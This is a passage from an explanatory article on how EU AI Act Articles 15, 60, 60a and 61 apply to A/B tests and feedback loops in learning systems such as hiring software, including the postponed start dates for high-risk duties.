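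The feedback-loop rule clearly fits a hiring model that trains on the choices recruiters make from its own rankings. It fits an input stuck at −1 less well, because the error begins in the input, but the general duty on errors and faults would cover that. The article does not require a rollback procedure, a quarantine or data lineage. It also does not make clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer trains a separate new model every night.

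Companies do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing the high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* page lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes supervised by authorities. The developer must write a plan covering the test's purpose, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring. According to Blue Note Logic's *Article 60*, the developer must also submit the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned and register the test. Participants must first give informed consent, under a requirement reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's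 *Article 61*. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states decide whether to allow such tests for some other products.

None of these articles would normally apply to an ordinary A/B test. A shop comparing two product rankings is not running a high-risk system, and neither is Cursor when it tries a new reward for Composer. Both could follow the NSA's advice, but neither the advice nor the articles would require them to check how an experiment affects later training data.

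By contrast, a company that sells hiring software will have to meet Article 15 in both arms of its A/B tests from December 2027, including the rule on feedback loops if the software keeps learning from recruiters. A live trial before the software goes on sale would also need a plan and consent under Articles 60 and 61. Those articles mainly cover systems that are not yet on the market, so a routine test of a small change to a released product would probably fall under Article 15 alone.
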